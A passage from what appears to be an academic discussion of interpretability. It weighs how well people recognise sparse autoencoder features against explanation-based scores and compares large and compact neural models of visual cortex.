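Paulo and Belrose's data on 56 SAE features provide some evidence about how often people can recognise a feature that no short phrase describes. People's accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and at 0.50 with detection scores, both of which depend on a written explanation. Features that people recognise therefore tend to be easier to describe, but there are many exceptions. Some of these may be features that no short phrase describes, and others may result from poor explanations or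 the small number of trials per feature. Trying several phrases for each feature that people recognise well would help to distinguish these cases.

Whether human and machine concepts will grow more alike is also a factual question. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the view that larger models will close the gap, but argue that superhuman systems will probably widen it. How widely compact models will apply is also an open question. Cowley and colleagues report that models of inferotemporal cortex, as well as V1 and V4, can be strongly compressed, which suggests that small models may exist even where short descriptions are rare.

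Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because researchers with different goals can both be right about the same feature. Paulo and Belrose want to measure whether a feature has something people can understand, separately from how well a language model describes it, so for them a written explanation only adds another source of error. Lad and colleagues want the description itself, so they can't leave it out.

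The choice of model also depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to predict a V4 neuron's responses should use Cowley and colleagues' large model, because it is more accurate than the compact ones. Someone who wants a theory of how V4 detects dots will accept slightly worse predictions from a compact model because they can analyse its mechanism. For an engineer who wants shorter answers from a chatbot, the word "lack" may be adequate, though it would be a poor way to explain to a colleague what the model has learned.
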